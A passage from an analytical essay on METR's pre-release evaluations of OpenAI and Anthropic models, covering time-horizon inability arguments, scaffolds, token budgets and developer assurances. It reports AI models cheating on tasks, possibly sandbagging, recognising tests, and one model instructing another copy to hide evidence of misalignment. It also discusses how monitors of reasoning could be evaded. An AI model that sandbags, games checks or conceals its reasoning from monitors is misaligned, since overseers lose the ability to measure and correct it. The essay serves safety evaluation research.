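4. All of this was true "with some margin" and would probably remain true after some further incremental development.

METR gave three grounds for its conclusion. GPT-5's measured capabilities were on trend and seemed far from sufficient for any of these dangers. Its written reasoning contained little evidence of sandbagging or of attempts to hide what it was doing. Background information from OpenAI gave no new cause for concern. The time horizon directly supports only the first ground. The other two are reasons to believe that the low horizon was genuine.

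METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) presents the reasoning review and a new checklist of questions for OpenAI as the methodological advances of the GPT-5 evaluation. The horizon method was already several months old. So METR was more willing to draw a conclusion in large part because of the access and information OpenAI provided. METR said the background information made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations.

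Only the fourth conclusion was new, and it answered METR's objection that assessing a finished model is too late. If METR had found a serious risk in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed. METR therefore stressed the importance of assessing models before or during training, with room for further development.

How far the conclusion reached depends on the meaning of "incremental", which METR's later account defines as an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, without meaningful changes to the model's architecture, tools or permissions. The conclusion therefore covered perhaps one more model generation of ordinary size. METR did not convert this limit into hours, but the time horizon grew by a factor of about 1.5 from o3 to GPT-5. Another increase of that size would bring GPT-5's horizon to about 3 hours 25 minutes, or to 6 hours 45 minutes if measured from the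 top of its confidence interval.

METR's wording also varies. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR first recalls finding that further incremental development was "unlikely" to pose risks through AI R&D automation or rogue replication. A few paragraphs later, it recalls finding this "very unlikely" without a dramatic break in the trend or a shift in architecture or affordances. METR gives no probability for either phrase, so a reader cannot tell whether it meant a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand. That difference is large for a catastrophic outcome, and the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues used as an illustration would separate the two.

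### From one more step to six more months

METR began its November evaluation by asking whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell within the range it had already judged safe. It concluded that the model was a "low-risk incremental improvement", because its time horizon was only 1.18 times GPT-5's and METR saw no risk-critical changes in architecture, affordances or training incentives. Results on two software projects that METR scored by hand, each estimated to take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, also supported this conclusion. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had, although the newer model got notably further in one attempt at a program that tells users when and where to stargaze.

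METR then replaced its definition of further development because it had come to see the old one as circular. The August conclusion had defined the permitted development by how capable the resulting model was, so if OpenAI's next model had turned out far stronger than expected, the conclusion would not have applied, rather than being false. That made it a poor guide for deciding whether to begin a training run, since nobody knows beforehand exactly how capable the model will be. METR said that forward-looking assessments should ideally be defined by inputs such as calendar time or computing power.

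The new conclusion covered the following six months and the models that OpenAI might build in that time. METR called AI R&D automation "unlikely" in that period, and rogue replication "very unlikely" after allowing for the gap between benchmark results and real-world performance.

This form has an advantage over the August one because events can prove it wrong. It covered only six months, which ended in spring 2026, and it applied only to OpenAI's agents and only if the trend held. METR hoped to work with developers to estimate how likely the trend was to break.

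METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) takes this development further with a plan to assess the risk from each AI company as a whole, at regular intervals, instead of focusing on a single model. METR would then combine the results into public assessments of the entire industry. It said the GPT-5 evaluation inspired the plan. An assessment of a company can cover unreleased models and internal use, which an assessment of one finished model leaves out, but it also needs more information that only the company has.

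### What OpenAI did with the findings

OpenAI's safety policy sets a "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and the company concluded that neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had reached it. In both system cards, OpenAI gave the same reason, that the model had shown modest improvement across the company's internal tests without meeting the High thresholds. It placed METR's findings after the results of those tests, at the end of the section on self-improvement.

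One of the tests resembles METR's measure because its problems were chosen by how long they took people. It has 20 research and engineering problems from inside OpenAI, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. The model must find and explain the cause. GPT-5 scored 2%, the highest of the models OpenAI compared. The problems took a whole team more than a day, so the result is consistent with a time horizon of a few hours, but the test doesn't measure performance on work of intermediate length.

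METR's findings were thus supporting evidence for a decision that OpenAI explained by citing its own results. But METR had assessed its own two threat models and had not tested either AI model against OpenAI's High threshold.

The outside support that the system card shows for OpenAI's ruling also rested partly on OpenAI's own word. In its summary of the November evaluation, OpenAI listed three reasons for METR's conclusion: the model's incremental progress, the view that a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either threat model, and robustness checks and developer assurances. Those assurances included OpenAI's confirmation that the results matched its expectations and that METR was not missing key information.

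### Claude horizons published without a safety conclusion

METR had estimated time horizons for 33 models on its original task suite when it announced a larger one (METR, 2026). It gives priority to evaluations that help assess risks from autonomy, but it sometimes measures a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Whatever the reason, its policy is to publish once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. A model's presence on METR's chart therefore doesn't mean that METR has judged it safe.

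Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes in March 2025, when it was among the strongest models available. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, cites a later METR figure of about 55 minutes, with an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes. METR's *Evaluation reports* page lists a separate report on the model, dated 4 April 2025, as a partnership with Anthropic.

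A forum thread started by tdko gives Claude Opus 4 an 80% time horizon of 20 minutes, the same as o3's. METR added Opus 4.1 to its chart in August, together with GPT-5. METR's two progress reports describe its work on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as risk assessment, but list Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 under other evaluations.

METR published its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, some weeks after Anthropic released the model. The estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, METR's longest up to then, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR attributed the high upper bound more to a shortage of long tasks than to the model's ability. It said it would be surprised if further investigation showed a horizon above 20 hours, based on its experience with the model and the model's performance on particular tasks and other benchmarks.

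A month earlier, METR had chosen 20 hours as a cautious ceiling for the models OpenAI might build by spring. Now the interval around its estimate for another company's existing model extended past 20 hours. METR's central estimate was still far below that, and it had sensible reasons to doubt the upper end. But it could no longer rule out a 20-hour horizon from the task results alone, and needed the judgement of people who had used the model.

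### What Anthropic concluded about Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5

In its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 taking autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". By October 2025, it had extended this claim to future models within a stated scope, although it framed the claim around sabotage rather than METR's two precursors.

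METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses that argument from outside the company. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other materials, and METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk. Anthropic said it largely agreed with METR's review and with a second review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, but did not endorse every concern in them. It believed more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

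In the Claude reviews, the developer wrote the safety case and the evaluator judged it, as Clymer and colleagues had expected. The time horizon is background in these reviews, whereas in METR's reports on OpenAI's models it is a premise, and a much higher figure would overturn the conclusion. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted that it had not collected its time horizons for Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 for that purpose, though they informed its impression of how capable recent Claude models were and how prone to cheating.

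Anthropic again drew the main conclusion about Opus 4.5, judging that the model did not cross AI R&D-4, a threshold in the company's safety policy at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) defines the threshold as the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. Low enough benchmark scores would have let Anthropic rule out the threshold without further argument, but Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the cutoff, so the benchmarks could not show whether it had crossed the threshold.

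Anthropic therefore also relied on a survey and on qualitative impressions of the model's work. The survey covered 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. The respondents knew its failings from daily use, but the survey was small and they were judging their employer's product.

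The reasoning behind the ruling does depend on the length of work. Anthropic expected that Opus 4.5 would be unable to stay coherent and direct itself for several weeks, as a junior researcher can, and would lack the judgement and ability to collaborate that long projects require. It predicted that frontier models would soon solve every well-defined short task that human experts can, and that their remaining limits would be in much longer work. Like METR's argument, this is the general kind that rests on what a model cannot do. But Anthropic did not measure a time horizon in weeks, and its comparison with a junior researcher rests on expert opinion.

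Anthropic did not expect the argument to last. It wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder, and considered it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolds were not very far from it. It committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would no longer have to rely on close calls about the threshold. In each report, it has to argue that the model is aligned or monitored well enough. Anthropic was preparing to stop relying on inability arguments in the same month that METR extended its own to OpenAI's next six months of development.

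### Other outside evaluators

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested for dangers similar to METR's two threat models, but with tasks designed for each. A chart of autonomy skills in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success rates on simplified AI R&D, simplified self-replication, and more basic skills that both would require. The chart gives the percentage of tasks completed, whereas METR measures time horizons in hours. These percentages relate more directly to each danger than a general software horizon does, but they are harder to extrapolate because they cannot rise above 100 and a new set of tasks starts a new scale.

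The security company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, reasoned more like METR. It tested OpenAI's models on hacking challenges, which it sorted by difficulty instead of human time. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Because GPT-5 failed the hard challenges, the company concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and could not automate an entire operation against reasonably well-defended targets.

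Irregular reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November with a larger set of challenges. The new model solved none of the six hard ones, but GPT-5 solved one. GPT-5's failure to solve any of the four hard challenges in August had therefore depended partly on which ones Irregular included, much as a time horizon depends on the task suite. Irregular drew conclusions only about the models it had tested, so it did not need to predict how quickly later ones would improve.

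## Checking that the test did not understate the model

In an inability argument, overestimating a model leads to some unnecessary caution, but underestimating it is more serious because the model may have an ability that the evaluator has ruled out. METR therefore looked for reasons why GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's true time horizon might be longer than the 2 hours 42 minutes it had measured, and asked whether any of them would change its conclusion.

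It would not take a very large measurement error for METR's worst case for April 2026 to reach its 20-hour ceiling. This would happen if the true horizons of OpenAI's models were all about one and a half times the measured ones.

### Other scaffolds

METR's main result came from its own scaffold for long tasks. It also tried Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming, and a simple scaffold with "autocompaction", which condenses the record of earlier work so that the agent can continue when its context window would otherwise be full. METR found that both seemed to do worse than its own scaffold. In Codex, the model's estimated 50% horizon was under an hour.

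For infrastructure reasons, METR could not run the alternative scaffolds on the same tasks. The difference in tasks probably does not explain the whole gap for Codex, since even METR's later change of task suite moved GPT-5's horizon by only 55%. A poor result in one scaffold also does not rule out a good result in another, which is a more serious limitation. METR suspected that Codex suited slightly different kinds of work, and it had spent much less time refining the autocompaction scaffold than its own.

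In February 2026 a METR researcher repeated the comparison with two other models on the larger task suite. METR (2026) compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct. Triframe and ReAct are METR's two usual scaffolds. ReAct is a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals.

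Neither company's scaffold had a clear advantage. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The transcripts suggest this is because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and can correct mistakes, whereas METR's tests run without human help. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user. In one attempt, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, noted at the last step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway.

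METR acknowledged that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for programming, might use Codex much better than GPT-5 does, but doubted that this would more than double the horizon. Even a doubling would exceed the margin in METR's projection. The November test is somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a specialised model and also did worse in Codex.

Other researchers have mostly found small differences between competent programming scaffolds. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by zero to eight percentage points, although tokens used per solved task varied up to 40-fold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models attempted 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in results, and the task for 32%. *Built on Broken Assumptions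 (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on chains of programming requests, where early mistakes can spoil later work. None of the three alternative scaffolds raised any model's success rate above its rate in a minimal one.

A difference of a few percentage points in success rate can still change the time horizon substantially. On the curve METR fitted to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, raising the success rate at the present horizon from 50% to 58% would lengthen the horizon by about half. Differences at the top of the range Vats and Golev found would therefore be enough to bring METR's worst case to its ceiling.

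The gaps are much larger when one scaffold is poorly suited to the work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software problems, and 12% in a general-purpose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% and 34%. An evaluator with an unsuitable scaffold can therefore miss most of what a model can do. METR's scaffolds performed about as well as the developers' products, so an error of that size is unlikely.

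The choice of scaffold may also matter less for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that published scores for GPT-4o on one programming benchmark ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The range may be narrower partly because scores near the top of the benchmark have less room to improve. The survey also found that developers' own scores were consistently 2 to 4% above the best open-source results, and attributed the difference to better prompts, selection among candidate answers and more computation.

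### A larger token budget

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a limit on them determines how long an agent can keep working. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest limit METR had ever used. It did so partly because OpenAI's interface did not let METR's scaffold request several replies at once, so each action used more tokens than usual.

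METR found that the model used its token budget productively but gained little beyond 5 million tokens. It recalculated the horizon at each level of token use, counting any attempt still unfinished at that level as a failure. The resulting curve shows when successes arrived under a limit of 32 million tokens, so it does not directly show how the model would behave with 100 million. But the curve is nearly flat after 5 million, which gives little reason to expect a large gain.

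METR tested this more directly in its February study. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR reran the tasks with 32 million, and the horizon barely changed.

Hacking tests have given different results. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular gave older and newer models unusually large token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Attempts at the highest limit cost around $10 on average.

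A larger token budget can greatly lengthen a measured time horizon. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured a hacking horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. AISI found gains of up to 59% in simulated attacks on whole networks when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

These findings do not refute METR's check. Lyptus stopped at a budget well below METR's, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not extend to all software work. But rogue replication may require an AI to steal computing power, and METR's horizon combines hacking with many other kinds of task. Even if the combined horizon has stopped rising, hacking ability could still be improving with more computation.

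AISI knowingly accepts some underestimation in its own time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold keep its results comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Horizons measured under the limit are useful for tracking progress, but an inability argument needs evidence of what the model can do without it.

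### Broken tasks

A model may fail a task because the task is faulty. METR manually reviewed many failed attempts by an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some failures seemed genuine, but in others the instructions were ambiguous or the task required tools or permissions the agent lacked. Without the seven tasks that METR considered problematic, the horizon was 3 hours 28 minutes.

METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it examined only failures. Removing tasks that the model failed can only improve its score, and a matching review of successes might have found faults that made some tasks too easy. The corrected figure is therefore probably too high as a best estimate, but the bias is safe for an inability argument because it tends to overstate what the model can do.

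The review may still have missed some faults. METR expected that removing other spurious failures would lengthen the horizon further, but not enough to affect its conclusion. Since GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, the faults did not hide a large difference between the two models, though they may have made both seem weaker than they were.

Some faults are in the surrounding software and can be hard to spot from the task itself. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave agents a different version of the program Node than the grader used. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt a component with its version and the grader then crashed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that how engineers configure the test computers can change scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models.

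### How to score cheating

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The monitor flagged 27 attempts, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them as cheating. The same monitor had detected 95% of a collection of known cheats by other models.

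METR scored the 14 attempts that involved cheating as failures. Although these were only about 4% of all attempts, scoring them this way lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. A change this large suggests that much of the cheating occurred on longer tasks, where METR has few results and each one affects the estimate more. The table shows how the scoring rule and the seven problematic tasks affect the result.

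| Treatment of the results | 50% horizon | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats count as failures | about 2 h 45 min | about 6 h |
| Cheats count as failures, seven tasks removed | 3 h 28 min | not reported |
| Cheats count as successes | about 3 h 48 min | about 10 h |
| Cheats count as successes, seven tasks removed | about 5 h 15 min | 17.4 h |

A model that cheats on a task has not shown whether it can do the work. Counting the cheat as a failure makes sense when comparing models on a benchmark, because the model has not demonstrated the ability, but it does not establish that the model lacks it. METR has found that AI systems are aware that this kind of cheating goes against the user's intentions and cheat anyway. Some of the 14 cheats may have come from a model that could have finished the task honestly, and others from a model that had no other way to succeed.

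Cheating can also reveal relevant skills. A model that breaks through the protections around a scoring program has shown a hacking skill that could help it escape human control, whereas copying an answer someone carelessly left in a file shows little ability. A single rule for all cheating does not account for this difference.

For an inability argument, counting cheats as successes is the more cautious choice. When METR did this and also removed the seven tasks, it estimated a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR said this "still seems far from concerning". But the central estimate is nearly twice the published one, and the upper end is close to METR's 20-hour ceiling before any allowance for future progress.

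Even the cautious version may understate the model's ability, because METR counted a cheat as a success only if it worked. If a model tried a cheat that failed, the attempt counted as a failure under both rules, even though an honest effort might have succeeded.

A third possibility is to discard the affected attempts. This avoids guessing what the model could have done, but it can remove most of the evidence about long tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, discarding them gave a horizon of 71 hours, compared with about 11 hours under the first rule and more than 270 hours under the second. Evaluators can learn more by repairing the flaw and running the task again. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task also affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may help. Repairs take time, though, and a capable model may find another flaw.

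### What two weeks of testing can rule out

The checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max make it unlikely that METR underestimated the model's time horizon severalfold, given the methods available in November 2025. They are weaker evidence against a 50% underestimate, which would be enough to bring METR's worst case to its ceiling. Removing faulty tasks and counting cheats as successes together changed the estimate by more than 50%, and METR did not test how these changes would combine with a better scaffold.

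Lack of time was one limit on METR's checks. METR says a time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. It had two weeks for the whole evaluation, and collected its main results only after it learned of the possible bug in its checkpoint, near the end of that period. METR could compare existing scaffolds, but could hardly develop a new one as thoroughly as a company or a large community of users might over several months. It also did not train the model further on the tasks, a step that Clymer and colleagues consider necessary for showing that a model lacks an ability.

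The February study shows what others had achieved with a few more months of work. GPT-5 had been public for half a year by then, and METR used newer versions of Codex and Claude Code, but neither gave a clear improvement. This suggests that METR had not overlooked a simple way to make the models much better at its tasks. The study is weaker evidence about unpublished specialised methods, or about kinds of work that the suite does not contain.

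The developer may also improve the model itself. After publishing its first results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model. In three of ten attempts, this checkpoint completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A bound on one checkpoint therefore may not apply to later ones, even under the same model name.

If horizons double every four months, a 50% improvement after release equals about ten weeks of progress. If the improvement helps only an old model, newer models will soon overtake that model. An improvement that also works on newer models is more serious, because it would raise the whole projection. The historical trend already includes some improvements of this kind. For example, METR developed Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview, so the horizons of later models reflect better scaffolds as well as better models. The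 projection would be too low only if elicitation methods improved faster than they had before.

Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, but much larger budgets can produce impressive results on some long tasks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, requires an agent to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. A single attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days.

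MirrorCode shows that, when someone is willing to pay for long attempts, a model can complete suitable work that would take a human weeks. A bound from a few hours of mixed software tasks does not cover such work. But this does not mean that METR's suite understates horizons by a factor of ten or more. Opus 4.7 is a much newer model than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it may have seen the original program during training. The work also suits an agent unusually well, because the agent can compare its program's output with the required output and correct the differences one by one.

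Teams of agents raise a similar problem. Triframe already uses several copies of a model for each action, and Claude Code can assign parts of a task to other agents, but neither has proved best for every model. METR's preliminary results suggested that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, while Opus 4.5 did better in the simpler ReAct.

METR also calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical "composite" agent that matches the best agent on each task. It was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic tasks. METR considered these figures much too high for any real agent with one attempt per task, because they are based on the luckiest results, chosen afterwards, and may include cheating. But a team can make many attempts and, where a program can check the answers, keep the one that passes. The composite agent's horizon gives an idea of how much such selection could add, though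 it does not include anything the agents might achieve by cooperating.

Teams can also work in parallel, an advantage that METR's definition of a task excludes. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could solve them at once. A model with a horizon of under three hours might therefore contribute to a very large project if someone could divide the work into short, checkable pieces. Further tests of scaffolds or token budgets on the same suite would not show how much of AI research or rogue replication can be divided this way.

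## Hidden ability and reliance on the developer's word

A model that cannot do a task and a model that deliberately fails it get the same score. Better scaffolds and larger token budgets don't distinguish the two cases, because these checks work only if the model is trying. A score also can't show what the developer knows, such as a prompting method that works far better than the evaluator's, or an internal result that contradicts the evaluator's. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked for hidden ability mainly by reading the model's written reasoning and comparing its scores with other evidence. METR relied on OpenAI's answers to its questions to find out what the company knew.

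### The search for sandbagging

METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from two checkpoints of the model. Of these, 31 came from RE-Bench tasks and 20 from the Subversion Strategy Evals, which test whether a model can plan how to evade oversight. The other 30 came from fictional workplace scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, leak information or let an executive die. The model did not take the harmful action in any of these 30.

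METR staff read the reasoning from all 30 workplace runs and ran a monitor based on GPT-5 over the other 51. The monitor flagged seven runs for signs of sandbagging, and the reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, METR's GPT-5 monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

Thirty-one clean transcripts are too few to rule out some sandbagging. Even if the monitor catches real cases as often as artificial ones, a model that held back in 12% of its RE-Bench attempts would still produce 31 clean transcripts about one time in twenty. If the model held back at that rate across the whole suite, its true success rate would be about 57% where METR measured 50%. On METR's fitted curve, the time horizon would then be roughly 40% longer, a little less than the 50% increase that would bring METR's worst case to its 20-hour ceiling.

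The sample is therefore fair evidence against frequent, openly planned sandbagging. It is much weaker evidence against sandbagging that is limited to the hardest tasks, or that the model carries out without stating its intention. None of the 81 transcripts came from HCAST, which supplied more than half of the suite's tasks. METR hoped to analyse the reasoning from all its main runs in future evaluations.

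The model's reasoning was also not always easy to interpret. As with GPT-5, METR found non-standard language, such as the phrase "code illusions" in a passage where the model was considering a possibly invalid solution.

METR admitted that its evidence was weak and that it was "not as confident as we'd like to be". Earlier models had shown considerable awareness of being tested, and METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily recognise a METR task. METR also doubted that its checks would find direct evidence of any sandbagging by the model.

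METR gave more weight to the agreement between its result and other evidence. The model's scores on other benchmarks showed the same modest improvement over GPT-5, and OpenAI had expected an improvement of about that size. One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, which METR thought was probably similar to tasks on which OpenAI had trained the model directly. Such training rewards success, so a model would have difficulty hiding a lot of skill on those tasks. To hide a large advantage, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have had to underperform by a similar amount on several tests and still land on the historical trend. This makes a large hidden advantage in ordinary programming unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about abilities that the benchmarks barely cover, such as evading fraud investigators.

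METR also argued that the model was too unreliable for sophisticated sabotage, since its 80% time horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours. If that figure came only from the model's own scores, the argument would be circular, because a sandbagging model would also look unreliable. METR avoided this by projecting the figure from earlier models, and added that research had found frontier agents bad at hiding complicated reasoning from monitors. But the projection would fail if the new model were a sudden leap in capability, and METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that it was not.

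### What OpenAI vouched for

METR sent OpenAI a list of questions called the Developer Assurances checklist. METR published a summary of the answers, said that it had not independently verified them, and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

In its answers, OpenAI indicated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR's reading of the transcripts depends heavily on the second statement, because penalising a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to leave them out of its reasoning while still acting on them.

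OpenAI said that METR's measurements fit the trend expected from increases in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods). It also said it saw no particular reason to think the model's reasoning would be harder to monitor than METR would assume. These answers support the claim that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not a leap in capability, and OpenAI was in a much better position than METR to know.

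OpenAI also stated that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance "drastically". A technique that lengthened the time horizon by half might not count as drastic, so OpenAI's statement might not cover it.

OpenAI's answers about internal use addressed a different risk, that the model might tamper with the evidence about itself. OpenAI said it was not relying on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation work, or letting it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. OpenAI also gave METR information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling, but outsiders cannot examine that information because it is confidential.

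Readers do not have OpenAI's exact wording for any of this. August's GPT-5 report had redactions in the same part. METR's Lucas Sato listed "additional details and specific language" about the checklist among the material removed, but said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

Such assurances could mislead even if they were honest, because OpenAI's staff could answer only from what they knew. They could not report an ability that nobody had yet drawn out of the model. The assurances are most useful as evidence that OpenAI did not already have a much better result than METR's, but they are weak evidence against an ability that neither organisation had found.

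### The two-week timetable

METR had little time to question the answers it received.

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR gets access to an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gets a version of that checkpoint with visible reasoning, and sends OpenAI the checklist |
| 7 | METR gets another checkpoint, also with visible reasoning |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical parts of the checklist |
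| 11 | METR learns that the 7 November checkpoint is the final one |
| 12 | METR learns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR took some of its supporting evidence from an early checkpoint that differed slightly from the model OpenAI released. This evidence includes 11 of the 31 RE-Bench transcripts in the sandbagging check and three of the five attempts at each of the long projects that METR scored by hand.

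The versions with visible reasoning came without "zero data retention", an arrangement under which OpenAI would keep no copy of what METR sent. An evaluator that wants to keep its tasks secret has a reason to run few of them without that arrangement, which may partly explain why METR read so few transcripts from its own suite.

### What OpenAI could block

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR described an informal understanding that they would check for confidential information and intellectual property but would not rule on its conclusions about risk. It said that their review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and that it could freely publish anything that depended only on access the public now had. OpenAI still had the legal right to block other conclusions. Once the model was public, METR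 could publish its time horizon without OpenAI's approval, but OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on the assurances and the visible reasoning, which were not public and which provided evidence that scores cannot. Readers learn less from a reassuring report when they cannot be sure that METR would have been free to publish an alarming one. For this reason, METR warned against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

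METR had been even more cautious about its first evaluations, of GPT-4 and Claude. It called them informal pilots or research collaborations, and did them under agreements that gave it no right or responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. It could not train GPT-4 further, and it had no access to the version OpenAI finally released.

### More access in 2026

METR tried a broader arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

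In June OpenAI gave METR more access and information for GPT-5.6 Sol than it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under much the same confidentiality terms. METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw reasoning, updated answers to the questionnaire from its risk report, and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold.

OpenAI's account of incidents inside the company may have been the most informative addition. In some of these incidents, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, and credited OpenAI's monitoring of internal use and its policy of not training against the model's written reasoning. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned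 to avoid detection.

That reasoning also weakens the evidence from 2025, since transcripts would show no sign of sandbagging whether a model never considered it or had learned to conceal it. METR wrote that evaluators cannot settle the question with traditional testing before release and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. By then METR was two months into a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received a chance to run the unreleased models, so it still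 depended on Anthropic's records being accurate and complete.

The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was also just below two, but it added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded that factor. METR had the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). An evaluator with only the public report would not have known how close to a factor of two Anthropic thought it was.

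METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

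METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Dependence on the companies under test

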